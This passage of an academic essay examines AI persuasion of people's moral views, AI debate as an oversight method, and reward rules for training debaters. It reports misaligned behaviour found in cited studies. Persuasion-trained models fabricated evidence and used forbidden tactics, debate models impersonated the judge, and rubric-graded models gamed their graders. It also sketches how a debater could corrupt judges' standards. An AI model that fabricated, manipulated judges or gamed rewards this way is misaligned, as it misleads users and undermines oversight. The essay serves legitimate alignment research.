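But each participant heard only arguments against their first rating. The chatbot would have argued the opposite side if the participant had started at the other end of the scale, much like Gorin's presidential candidate, who chose her policies by looking at the polls. Participants could fairly object to this even if they accepted every consideration the chatbot raised.

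Participants rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots as equally likeable and convincing, so Teng and colleagues infer that the participants did not notice the influence. That inference is weak, since a person can notice that someone is trying to change their mind and still find them pleasant.

The conversations had little consistent effect on how much punishment participants thought people deserved. Teng and colleagues point out that they had told the chatbot to target only immorality ratings. But on Gibbard's expressivist view, to think an act less wrong is to accept different norms for guilt and anger, and one might expect that change to affect more than one rating. Perhaps some participants changed their use of the scale more than their attitude.

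### Two chatbots with opposite principles

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One argued from deontology, the view that people must follow certain moral rules even when breaking them would do more good. The other argued from utilitarianism, the view that people should maximize overall well-being. Each person was randomly assigned to one of the chatbots, so regression to the mean can't explain the differences between the groups. In the first study, 124 people answered 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed every dilemma with their chatbot and answered again, and two weeks after that they answered alone again.

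To score the answers, Lyu and colleagues used a method called process dissociation, which Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski introduced to the study of moral dilemmas in 2013. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act would do more good than harm, so utilitarians accept it and deontologists reject it. In the other ten it would do too little good, so both reject it. The method assumes that a person answers by consequences with probability U and, when they don't, rejects the harm on principle with probability D. This gives

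U = P(reject, too little good) − P(reject, more good)

D = P(reject, more good) / (1 − U).

Someone who rejects the harm in nine of the ten dilemmas where it does too little good, and in three of the ten where it does more good, has U = 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and D = 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. The two scores can rise or fall separately, which a simple count of "utilitarian answers" would not show.

Each chatbot raised people's scores on the corresponding moral theory and left their scores on the other roughly unchanged. In standardized units, people who talked to the deontological chatbot went from −0.23 to 0.60 on the deontological score and were still at 0.37 two weeks later. People who talked to the utilitarian chatbot went from −0.24 to 0.60 on the utilitarian score and were at 0.44 two weeks later.

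This is stronger evidence of a lasting effect than Teng and colleagues have, but the first study had no group that answered without a chatbot. Participants also saw the same 20 dilemmas each time, so they could have repeated conclusions they remembered from the discussion without having changed their general outlook.

A second study, with 274 Americans, did include a group without a chatbot and found similar effects on the scores. The participants then said whether they agreed with 11 new policies that their local government was supposedly considering, and whether they would vote for them. Lyu and colleagues estimated how much each chatbot had changed these answers by changing participants' moral inclination. This indirect effect of the deontological chatbot lowered the intention to vote for each of the 11 policies and agreement with ten. On a seven-point scale, it lowered agreement by 0.52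 points for guaranteeing free choice on abortion, 0.31 for allowing torture in the interrogation of terrorists, and 0.22 for banning most private gun ownership. The utilitarian chatbot had no significant indirect effect on any policy.

The researchers assigned the chatbots at random, but they could not assign people's moral inclinations, so something else, such as religion, may explain why people with strong deontological inclinations dislike these policies.

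If the estimates are right, people changed their views on guns and abortion after conversations about neither. That need not be a fault. Someone who comes to accept a rule against harming people might then notice that torture breaks it, and she would be reasoning well. It is harder to see what single rule would count against abortion rights, gun restrictions, compulsory vaccination and legal prostitution alike. All of these policies were new, and Lyu and colleagues had predicted opposition to new policies because a person who worries about doing wrong can feel safer leaving things as they are. If that is the explanation, the same people might have defended the same policies had they already been law. Blackburn would have us ask what we think of a sensibility that responds to whether a policy is already law, and in the case of torture most of us would think badly of it.

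### What lasting two weeks can show

Lyu and colleagues say that people whose views were still changed after two weeks had internalized the arguments and were not just going along with the chatbot. This is plausible, since politeness to a chatbot should wear off. But an attitude may also last because nothing has challenged it. During that time, nobody arranged for the participants to hear the other chatbot's arguments, learn anything new about the cases, or examine how they had been thinking. So the fact that an attitude lasted two weeks does not mean it survived an improving change, which is the test for error in Blackburn's account.

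In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, the two groups began with almost the same scores and were still well apart two weeks after the conversations. If lasting that long counted in favour of an outlook, it would count in favour of both groups' outlooks.

A more informative follow-up would bring both groups back to talk to the other chatbot. If people kept their new outlook after hearing the best case against it, the outlook would have survived something most of us count as an improvement. If they adopted whichever outlook they had heard defended last, we would have little reason to trust either change.

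An attitude also isn't wrong just because it fades, since people forget good reasons too. The deontological scores slipped back significantly between the discussion and the follow-up, while the utilitarian scores did not, but it would be strange to count this in favour of utilitarianism.

### Counterarguments for younger and older adults

Participants in these conversations could reply. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) tested fixed arguments on 56 people aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83 in Japan. It used two well-known dilemmas about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In the switch dilemma, a bystander can divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a bridge into its path.

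After judging each case, participants watched a recording of ChatGPT writing arguments against the side they had taken, read the arguments aloud, and judged again. In the switch dilemma 32% changed sides, and in the footbridge dilemma 37% did. Older adults changed sides more often than younger ones (39% against 23% for the switch, and 41% against 32% for the footbridge), though the overall difference between the age groups fell just short of statistical significance.

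Every participant saw a counterargument, so we don't know how many would have changed sides if the researchers had asked again without one. An experimenter also reminded each participant of their first answer before showing them the counterargument, and some may have felt they ought to give way.

Knowing who changed sides may not tell us whether the arguments were good. Neither general trust in AI nor earlier experience with chatbots made a significant difference. People who had found a dilemma difficult were more likely to change sides, and in the switch dilemma, so were people who had been less confident. Among the older adults, those who changed sides on the footbridge dilemma had scored lower on nine of ten tests of cognitive ability.

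A person who finds a question difficult has good reason to listen to arguments about it, and someone who can't answer an argument may be right to give way. So the last finding isn't necessarily a sign that the AI took advantage of people who couldn't answer it. Tamura and colleagues say they can't tell from their design whether people were updating sensibly, conforming or giving in to undue persuasion, because the dilemmas have no correct answer. Knowing which arguments moved people would still help, because readers could then judge those arguments for themselves.

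### AI debates on questions without an answer key

In all three of these studies, people heard from one AI system with no opponent. Debate is supposed to correct for this. Before 2025, researchers tested it mainly on questions with known answers. Early experiments found that short debates didn't help people answer reading-comprehension questions, but later ones found that debates helped judges when only the debaters could see the text.

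Carro and colleagues moved to subjective questions. They started with 300 and kept the 145 that each of four AI models answered the same way when the wording changed. The models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, then debated one another before a less capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The researchers first let a debater choose its side after telling it about a judge whose character clashed with its recorded view. For instance, a debater that put duty above retribution might be told that the judge was vindictive and approved of vigilantes. Debaters often switched to the side that such a judge would like, but they rarely switched when the researchers didn't describe the judge. The judge they were trying to please was fictional, since the researchers had told the real one to be objective.

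All four models won more often when they argued for their own recorded view. But when another model, GPT-5-chat, compared single arguments a debater had made for each side of a question, it tended to choose the ones against the debater's recorded view. It rated them clearer and more relevant, and they cited more evidence.

These results differ partly because they measure different things. Claude 3.5 Haiku read whole debates, including an opponent's replies, and decided which side was right. GPT-5-chat read isolated arguments by the same debater without having to decide who was right. Similarly, a person can admire a clever defence of bribery and still vote against it.

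The choice of questions may explain the rest. Many were easy, such as whether a judge should take a bribe to let a criminal go, or whether a personal trainer should claim qualifications he doesn't have. The debaters seem to have agreed about many of these cases, and the AI judge probably agreed with them. If so, a model arguing for its own view was usually also arguing for the side the AI judge already favoured, and it would have won more often even if its beliefs had no effect on how well it argued. The verdicts fit this explanation. In debates where both sides spoke at once, the AI judge gave 24 verdicts on each question, and on average about 85% of them went to the same side, whichever models were arguing. Carro and colleagues also conclude that the judge's prior views played a substantial part.

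The weaker side is harder to defend, which could also explain the quality ratings. A debater defending taking a bribe must find examples and attack the obvious objections, while its opponent can win by saying very little. Carro and colleagues offer a different explanation. They suggest that lying takes people more effort and leads them to tell more elaborate stories, but say it is unclear whether this applies to AI.

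They take the win rates as evidence for the central claim behind debate, that the liar has the harder task. That seems premature. A better test would take questions on which two equally skilled models disagree, and compare how well each argues for the same side, which only one of them believes.

We can't tell from either measure who gave good reasons. Wins depend on what persuaded the judge, and a clear argument full of examples can still be propaganda. GPT-5-chat did rate arguments for relevance, but people with different norms disagree about which considerations are relevant to a moral question.

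Some wins came from speaking order rather than from the reasons given, and speaking order has no bearing on whether bribery is wrong. When the debaters took turns, the one who spoke second in each round won significantly more than half the time in five of the six pairings of models. The second speaker could answer an argument before its opponent could defend it, and also had the last word.

### AI judges of moral questions

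Order also matters when AI systems reach a moral verdict together. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, used the 1,000 disputes that had most divided a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Pairs of models drawn from GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash spent up to four rounds debating who was to blame. There was no separate judge, so a debate produced a verdict only if the models agreed on one.

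When two models answered at the same time and then read each other's answers, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only 3.1% of its debates with Claude and 0.6% of those with Gemini, while the other two models changed theirs in 28% to 41% of debates. GPT-4.1 was much more easily swayed when the models took turns. It and Claude agreed within one round nearly 90% of the time if Claude answered first, but only about 40% of the time if GPT-4.1 did. Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimate that seeing another model's verdict earlier in the same round made the odds that GPT-4.1 would give the same verdict about nine times higher, but hardly changed the odds for Claude.

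When models began a debate in disagreement and ended in agreement, their stated values also moved closer together, much more than in debates that never reached agreement. This convergence and the models' explanations are consistent with persuasion by reasons, but a model that copies a verdict can also copy the reasons given for it. At least some of the agreement must have had another cause, because it depended on the order of speaking, which doesn't change the facts of a quarrel.

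To study single AI judges, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 disputes from the same forum and had an AI system rewrite them, telling it to preserve the moral conflict. Four models then judged the different versions. Trivial edits, such as a different time of day, changed 7.5% of the verdicts, about as often as a model disagreed with itself on the same text. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3%. The way the researchers asked for a verdict mattered even more. They tried three ways, including asking for the explanation before the verdict and giving no instructions at all, and a model gave the same verdict all three ways in only 35.7% of cases.

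They also added single sentences meant to sway the judge. In one version, the narrator reports that most people they talked to thought they had overreacted, and this made the models more likely to blame the narrator. This resembles move 2 in the debate about hens, where A warns the judge what her friends will think. One could defend the models here, because the narrator's friends might know something about the quarrel. A change in judgment is harder to defend when only the point of view has changed. When narrators insisted that they had done nothing wrong, it often backfired.

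AI judges can also side with whoever is speaking. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite work by Myra Cheng and colleagues, who gave models opposing framings of disputes from this forum. The models affirmed both sides in nearly half of the cases. A user who asked such a model whether she was right would learn very little from a "yes", because her opponent would probably have gotten the same answer.

A verdict that changes easily may still be right. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that verdicts changed most often in morally ambiguous disputes, where a sensible judge may be close to undecided and a small change in presentation could sway her either way. People may be just as sensitive to how someone tells a story, and neither study ran the same tests on human judges. The models are also old, and newer ones may be more consistent. But if an AI judge's verdict changes with the order of speakers or the wording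 of the instructions, it is poor evidence that the winner had the better reasons.

### Persuasion where there is an answer key

When a question has a known answer, researchers can check whether the answers people are persuaded to accept tend to be right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, using 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability. Students answered all 30, then discussed five with an AI advisor that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer, true or false. In the first four conversations, the advisor was always right, right half the time, or always wrong. In the fifth, it always opposed the student's answer to a question the student had been unsure about.

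Students learned the correct answer after each conversation in the first experiment, but not in the second. The table shows how often the advisor persuaded them in the fifth conversation.

| Advisor's record in the first four conversations | Students learned the answers | Students didn't learn the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

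Given how unsure the students were, Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. Students who learned the answers came to trust a bad advisor less, though still too much. When students didn't learn the answers, a bad record made no difference to how persuasive the advisor was. Moral debates resemble the second experiment because nobody shows the judge the correct answer afterwards. A critic could tell her that a debater had misled her about hens before, but if that dispute was over what counts as a reason, she would have to take the critic's side in it to believe she had been misled.

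The experiments also tested whether truth gives a persuader an advantage. Neither experiment found one in the fifth conversation. In the first experiment, the advisor won over 76% of students when it argued for the true answer and 82% when it argued for the false one, which is not a significant difference. The advisor did do better when it was right in the first conversation, when it had no track record yet and the question was one the student had been very confident about. Across the two experiments, it won over 84% of the students it disagreed with in that conversation when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. This comparison was exploratory, but the result makes sense, because students who were confident and right probably knew something that the confident but wrong students didn't, which helped them resist.

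In a third experiment, with 420 students, the advisor argued against a correct answer that the student had been very confident about. Students who talked with it gave up the correct answer 42% of the time, while 17% of those who saw only a one-line message stating the false answer gave it up. The extra persuasion toward the false answer came from what the advisor said in the conversation.

None of these students heard an opponent, so the results don't refute the claim that in a debate it is harder to lie than to expose a lie. They do let us work out how much being persuaded by a single advisor tells us. Suppose an advisor is equally likely to be right or wrong. With the figures from the first conversation, the share of persuaded people who end up with the true answer is

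0.84 / (0.84 + 0.57) ≈ 0.60.

For the fifth conversation in the first experiment, the share is 0.76 / (0.76 + 0.82) ≈ 0.48, no better than a coin toss. If an advisor persuaded people of true and false answers equally often, the share would be exactly one half, and people would learn nothing about the answer from having been persuaded.

To make the same calculation for a moral question, we would need to know how often a persuader succeeds when it argues for the right side. Realists and expressivists can both use their own moral views to say which side that is, but then they aren't learning it from the persuasion. The experiments do show that AI systems can move people in either direction. Teng and colleagues' chatbot made people both stricter and more lenient, and Lyu and colleagues got opposite results from two chatbots built on the same model. When a persuader can do this, the fact that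 it moved someone isn't evidence of which side is right. The considerations it raised may still be good ones. A participant who hears that the manager's favouritism cheated a better candidate can rightly count that against the manager. Her reason is then what happened to the candidate, which would count just as much if it had failed to move her.

In Teng and colleagues' experiment, the push towards strictness raised ratings by 1.25 points on average, while the push towards leniency lowered them by only 0.39. Perhaps the case for strictness was better. Or perhaps people who start out lenient about a teacher with a ruler haven't thought much about it, or find it embarrassing to defend the teacher to a chatbot that keeps asking about the child. We could call the larger shift a moral version of the truth advantage only if we already thought that the stricter ratings were right.

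## What AI debaters should be rewarded for

Training makes an AI debater better at whatever earns its reward, so a designer must decide what to reward even without a neutral test for propaganda. The table describes four possible rules for debater A in the debate about caged hens, and the same rules would apply to B.

| Reward rule | What the designer collects | What earns the reward |
|---|---|---|
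| Verdict rule | The judge's decision at the end | Winning |
| Shift rule | The judge's moral rating before and after the debate | The size of the change towards A's side |
| Survival rule | The same two ratings, and a third after the judge has learned what methods A used, heard B's reply and waited some weeks | The part of the change that remains |
| Reasons rule | Norms written before the debate, and the judge's rating of A's reasons under those norms | A high rating |

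### Paying for the verdict

Irving and colleagues proposed the verdict rule. It is the easiest of the four to apply because the designer needs only the judge's decision. Blackburn could defend it when the designer already approves of the judge's sensibility. Stevenson could accept it too, but only as a moral decision to trust this judge.

Kovařík and Carey's formal model of debate shows how much then depends on the judge. In their simplest version, a world w is a long list of features, such as whether caged hens suffer. The question is about a function f that gives each world a number from 0 to 1. The debaters know every feature of the actual world, while the judge knows only how likely the possible worlds are. A and B announce their answers, a and b, and then take turns revealing one feature at a time. They don't lie, because the judge could check a false claim and penalise it. After N turns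 each, the judge's estimate is the average of f over the worlds that fit what she has learned, weighted by their probability:

f̂ = E[f | revealed features].

A's reward is |f̂ − b| − |f̂ − a|, and B's is the negative of that. So each debater gets a higher reward when the estimate is close to its own answer and far from its opponent's.

If f depends on at most N features, either debater can reveal all of them. The judge's estimate then equals f(w), so best play leads to the true answer. If f depends on even one more feature, the error can be as large as the scale allows.

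In this model, f is both the truth the debate should reach and the rule the judge uses to get from facts to an answer. This is harmless if the question is how far away the Moon is. But if the question is how wrong it is to buy the eggs, an expressivist will say that the judge uses her sensibility to get from facts to an answer. The model then guarantees only that a long enough debate produces the verdict she would give if she knew every fact she cares about. Such a debate is valuable because it corrects verdicts that rest on a missing fact, but it doesn't help if she cares about the wrong things.

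Kovařík and Carey also study debates in which each feature is independent evidence. Each argument then shifts the judge's log-odds by a fixed amount, where log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of yes to the probability of no. An invented example shows the difference. Three judges start undecided, with log-odds of 0, and each debater makes one argument. B points out that poor families rely on cheap eggs, which subtracts 1 for every judge. A can either report that the hens suffer (move 1) or warn the judges that their friends would despise a vote for B (move 2).

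| Judge | Effect of move 1 | Effect of move 2 | A's best move | Final log-odds | Final probability that buying is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | +2 | 0 | Move 1 | +1 | 73% |
| Beth | +0.5 | +3 | Move 2 | +2 | 88% |
| Carl | +0.5 | 0 | Move 1 | −0.5 | 38% |

The hens suffer equally in all three debates. Only the judges' responses differ, and these determine who wins and which argument A learns to use. Kovařík and Carey suggest modelling a biased judge as one who starts with the wrong probabilities, but Beth may have the right probabilities for every fact about hens, farms and friends. Kovařík and Carey also prove that when debaters can choose their answers freely in this kind of debate, both do best by announcing the estimate the judge will end up with. Both would say 88% to Beth and 38% to Carl.

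They also propose reversing the order of speaking as a simple check. If this changes the debaters' rewards a lot, the debate probably isn't tracking the truth. The check needs no moral view and would catch some bad debates. But Beth passes it, since adding 3 and subtracting 1 gives the same total in either order.

In experiments on questions with known answers, the verdict rule led models to exploit the judge. When Kenton and colleagues trained their mathematics model without an opponent, it learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 60% of the way through training, it did so almost every time. This behaviour didn't develop when the model had an opponent, but the opponent exploited the judge in a different way. In early trials it won almost every debate by writing very long critiques, until the researchers limited them to 150 words.

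The opponent was also told to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions. By the end of training, it looked for faults just as aggressively as an opponent without that instruction, because it received more reward when the solution lost. A designer who rewards debaters for winning therefore can't expect much from asking them to be fair.

Rewarding persuasion does not always make a model worse. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) reports a benefit from it, using debates about reading-comprehension questions. The paper can distinguish a debater's win rate from the judge's accuracy because every question has a right answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that a critic improved an AI judge's verdicts on code and logic problems only if the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct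 answers from incorrect ones. A designer can measure that ability for code, but would need a moral view to say which of two systems is better at telling right from wrong in the treatment of hens.

### Paying for the size of the shift

Under the verdict rule, A gains nothing by moving a hostile judge halfway or by strengthening the view of a judge who already agrees. The shift rule rewards both, and it makes stubborn judges especially valuable because they have further to move.

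Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small language models under almost exactly this rule, using records of trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. The model played a prosecutor limited to a fixed list of evidence. Another AI system played a juror and reported its probability of convicting after each of three rounds. The prosecutor's reward was the rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

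Training made the models much more persuasive. Against a stubborn juror, who began at 0.1, one model's average shift rose from 0.49 to 0.86. It made up about one piece of evidence per trial before training and more than six afterwards. The trained model fabricated evidence in nearly all trials with the stubborn juror and in 73% of trials with a neutral juror, who began at 0.5. The models also fabricated more in two settings they hadn't been trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

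Wei and colleagues checked which tactics were associated with large shifts, after allowing for how strong each case was. Misrepresentation and false information ranked near the top, but so did ordinary logical argument. The shift rule therefore doesn't discourage good reasons, but it rewards a shift equally however the debater brings it about. Making up evidence may be easier to learn than finding the best use of the evidence on the list.

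The prosecutor had no opponent and the juror wasn't human. There is similar evidence from people, though the effect is much smaller. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that one kind of persuasion training made chatbots 2.3 percentage points more persuasive and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Overall, 81% of the chatbots' claims were accurate. Fine-tuning the same models on examples made them 4.9 points more accurate without making them significantly more persuasive. So persuasiveness and accuracy don't always trade off, but a designer who rewards only persuasion has no reason to expect accuracy as well. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) found that reinforcement learning made even small models significantly more persuasive.

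None of the three expressivists has good reason to defend the shift rule. The rule resembles Stevenson's description of moral argument as an effort to change attitudes, but he didn't claim that the person who changes them most has argued best.

### Paying for shifts that survive

In another invented example, 100 judges all start on B's side. Move 1, the finding about the hens, shifts 30 of them, and 27 keep the new view after they learn how A persuaded them and hear B's reply. Move 2, the warning about friends, shifts 50, but only 10 keep the new view. Most of the others are embarrassed to learn that A picked the warning because it works on people who fear rejection.

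Suppose all the shifts are the same size, and A earns one point for each. The shift rule then gives A 30 points for move 1 and 50 for move 2, so A learns to talk about friends. The survival rule gives A 27 points for move 1 and 10 for move 2, so A learns to talk about hens.

Blackburn could defend at least part of the survival rule. Most of us count learning how someone persuaded us and hearing the other side as improvements, so a view that survives both has passed a small version of his test. The delay adds less if nothing challenges the view in the meantime.

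The rule depends on the quality of the disclosure, and A may not be able to explain its own methods. Wei and colleagues gave their models fabricated claims and asked whether each was a true fact about the case. The longer a model had trained, the more often it accepted the same false claims. A designer would do better to have someone other than A write the disclosure from the transcript and records of what A says to other judges.

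B also needs enough turns to reply. Kovařík and Carey describe arguments that take one turn to make and several to answer, which let a dishonest debater stall until the judge runs out of patience. If B gets only one turn, a claim that takes three turns to refute will go unrefuted. B may also reply with propaganda. Perhaps the three judges who gave up their new view after move 1 did so because B frightened them about the price of food.

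Now suppose A learns to spend the first half of the debate persuading judges that ordinary people can't assess moral questions for themselves, and that the opinions of people they admire are the best guide to right and wrong. Then it makes move 2. Again 50 judges shift, but this time 45 keep the new view.

Disclosure now has little effect. When the judges learn that A mentioned their friends to sway them, they think A was right to mention such an important consideration. When B replies that the friends' contempt has nothing to do with hens, the judges think B misunderstands ethics. The survival rule gives A 45 points here, far more than the 27 for move 1, so A will learn to change the standards by which judges decide whether to keep a view.

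Adding a rule against changing judges' standards would also exclude some persuasion that most of us would regard as moral education. Suppose A had instead persuaded the judges that an animal's pain matters whether or not the animal is a pet, and then reported how much the hens suffer. That could also shift 50 judges and leave 45 with the new view, the same numbers as the first strategy, which most of us would regard as indoctrination.

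*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in general. In its example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He would at first rate this at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further showing at +100. If the designer uses Bob's ratings at the time, the system loses 100 points once and then gains 100 at each step, so converting him yields a net gain over three or more steps. If the designer always uses his initial ratings, the system leaves him alone. But if Bob already believed the conspiracies when training began, the same rule would reward the system for keeping him that way.

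Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable. They compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences a system should serve, and conclude that each either permits bad influence or is so cautious that the system should often do nothing. The survival rule uses the judge's later standards, so it can reward A for corrupting them, but if we used only her earlier standards, A would get no reward for improving them.

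### Paying for good reasons

Gibbard, who explains good reasons by the norms people accept, could defend the reasons rule. Before the debate, the designer writes down such norms, which might include "Count what happens to the hens, to farmers and to people who buy food. Don't count what anyone will think of you." The judge then rates each reason under those norms, and A earns the rating even if B wins the vote. Under the example norm, move 1 scores well and move 2 scores badly.

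Designers already train models in a similar way on questions with no simple answer key. They give an AI grader a rubric, or list of criteria, and reward the model for the weighted share of criteria that the grader says the model has met. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied this method on medical and scientific questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* and found two ways it can fail.

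A weak grader gives credit that an answer hasn't earned. For example, it may accept an answer that meets only half of a two-part criterion. In medicine, three stronger AI judges unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that a weak grader had newly credited, and this share rose to 65% during training. With a better grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

Even a good grader couldn't make up for an incomplete rubric. In the medical experiment with the better grader, three strong AI judges preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were longer, less accurate and less relevant. About 90% of the rubric's weight went to things an answer should contain, and only about 9% to faults it should avoid. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this is because it is much easier to list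 what an answer should contain than every way it could mislead.

Norms for moral debate would probably have the same weakness. A designer might easily write norms such as "mentions the effects on animals" and "acknowledges the strongest opposing point". Debater A could then learn to do both in every speech while still relying on the judge's fear of her friends to persuade her.

A designer could also combine rules, rewarding the shift and deducting something for each bad method. Wei and colleagues did this with a list of 11 misaligned strategies, deducting 0.3 for each one the model used. A shift of 0.86 that used two of them would then earn 0.26, less than a shift of 0.5 that used none. After training, the two main models used fewer than half as many of these strategies as before, but their persuasiveness improved by only about 27%. The penalty reduced coercion more than falsehood.

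Other remedies worked less well. When the researchers only told the models which strategies were acceptable, further training for persuasion removed most of the benefit. In some of their written reasoning, the models correctly noted that a tactic was forbidden just before they used it. Training the models to recognise fabricated evidence made them almost perfect at it, but hardly changed how often they used misaligned strategies.

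The reasons rule also works poorly with the judges whom A taught to defer to people they admire. If the written norm says only "Count considerations that bear on whether the act is wrong", these judges will sincerely report that their friends' contempt bears on it. They will give A high marks under the stated norms because A has changed how they interpret those norms. The more specific norm about hens, farmers and buyers would be harder to reinterpret, but it would work because the designer had already settled the disputed question.

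### Who writes the norms

This gives moral power to whoever writes the norms. Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, show how great that power can be. Their AI judge scores each side on logic and on ethics, then combines the scores using weights the user chooses. They ran ten debates for each setting between an "Empiricist" and a "Supernaturalist" on whether free will exists. The Empiricist did better when the judge considered only logic and when it considered both. When the judge considered only ethics, under a duty-based theory, the Supernaturalist did better with similar arguments.

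The best reply to the worry about power is that if the designer publishes the norms, other people can at least see them and argue against them. For example, a user might see that a debate over whether free will exists is set to be judged by which side is more ethical, and object to that odd standard. The verdict rule gives just as much power to whoever chooses the judge, but hides it in the judge's unstated standards.

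Publication doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice a questionable norm, though. Wei and colleagues' list of misaligned strategies includes "social punishment", which would presumably cover A's warning about the friends, and "belief coercion". One of their examples of belief coercion is "I urge you to update your belief", but Stevenson thought that all moral claims do something like this. Yet the researchers class anchoring as acceptable, though the term usually means letting an initial figure or comparison pull later judgments towards it. These decisions are reasonable for a study of fabricated evidence, but they would be contestable moral rulings in a system for moral debate.

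Norms against emotional speech are an especially tempting mistake because graders can easily detect emotional language. They would exclude the demagogue, but also Martin Luther King's refrain and the moving account of poverty in Stevenson's dole example. They would favor whichever side benefits if the judge feels nothing. A would have to describe a hen's life in terms of floor area and bone fractures, while B could discuss prices as usual.

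AI judges may introduce this bias even if nobody writes such a norm. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared AI judges' predictions about which arguments would change a person's mind with what had persuaded people. The AI judges gave too little weight to emotional engagement and novelty, and too much to signs of credibility. A debater trained with such a judge might learn to avoid a vivid description that people would rightly find moving. Word limits could have a similar effect. Kenton and colleagues admit that theirs prevented critics from explaining subtle points, and 150 words also leaves little room to describe a hen's life.

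A better norm would base the reward on what the judge's emotion is a response to. A's description could earn full marks if it makes the judge angry about something that really happens to hens and that she should weigh under the norms. A fact-checker can help establish whether it happens, but whether she should weigh it is still a moral judgment.

### What the safeguards can detect

A judge's rating of reasons is also an attitude, so a debater can learn to shift it. A second judge who checks the rating also has attitudes that a debater can shift. More judges can't remove this problem, but they can make it harder to exploit, and each available safeguard catches some kinds of bad influence.

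A designer could refuse to reward any argument with a false premise. That would exclude the six invented pieces of evidence in an Old Bailey trial, but not the warning about scornful friends, if they really would be scornful, or an accurate description of the worst farm in the country. It also wouldn't exclude A's lessons in deference, which need not contain any false claims about hens or friends.

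**Swapping sides.** The designer can run each debate twice, with A and B exchanging positions, and average A's results to show how much of A's success comes from skill. In Carro and colleagues' debates on moral and other subjective questions, OpenAI's o3 model won more than 70% of the time, even though each model argued both sides of every question. If the same side wins whoever defends it, skill isn't the explanation, but we can't tell from swapping whether that side won because it had the better reasons or because the judge favoured it all along.

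**Judges with different norms.** Ann, Beth and Carl could judge the same debate. If A's reward is the average of their shifts in log-odds, moves 1 and 2 each earn 1 point, because Beth's strong response to move 2 makes up for the other two judges' indifference. If A's reward is the smallest of the three shifts, move 1 earns 0.5 and move 2 earns nothing. Rewarding the smallest shift can therefore discourage appeals that work only on people with one outlook.

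It may also discourage good reasons. If we add a fourth judge who thinks animal suffering doesn't matter, move 1 earns nothing either, and A has no incentive to mention the hens. A panel can also agree for bad reasons, such as a prejudice its members all learned from the same broadcaster. AI judges from different companies may share faults too, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge about their own panel.

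People who did not hear A's lessons in deference could rate the reasons A gave afterwards. Suppose they give the warning about friends 2 out of 10, while the judges who heard the lessons give it 8. The gap shows that A has changed the judges' standards, but not whether the change was for the worse, since judges who had just learned to take animal pain seriously might differ from the new raters by as much. If the designer rewards A only according to the new raters' scores, A can't gain by corrupting the judges, but it also can't gain by showing that the raters' norms are mistaken.

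Kovařík and Carey suggest holding a further debate about whether a debater argued fairly, and a designer could also hold one about the norms. They warn that such a debate may be harder to judge than the original question. It probably would be in the hen example, because the judge would have to decide what counts as a reason without relying on the norms in dispute.

**Changing the written norms.** Some safeguards make it harder to exploit the wording of a rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes how to find and repair defects in rubrics before training. Rubric dropout leaves out some criteria at random at each training step. Both could stop A from learning to recite whatever the norms mention. But if the norms tell judges to defer to the people they admire, A will still learn to appeal to those people, and to do so more sincerely and thoroughly.

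Keeping some tests out of the reward also helps. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a stronger judge from a different model family grades the answers every 20 training steps, but its grades don't affect training. The paper notes that this judge isn't a source of truth either. For a moral debate, the designer could reward A under the reasons rule and occasionally measure how many shifts survive disclosure and reply. If the ratings rose while fewer shifts survived, A would probably be learning to please the raters in ways that judges reject once they understand them. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most associated with successful persuasion, and this check might well expose it.

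The check wouldn't detect the lessons in deference, because 45 of those 50 shifts survive. The designer would have to read the debates to find these lessons, and would object to them only if they thought that asking one's friends is a poor way to find out how to treat a hen.
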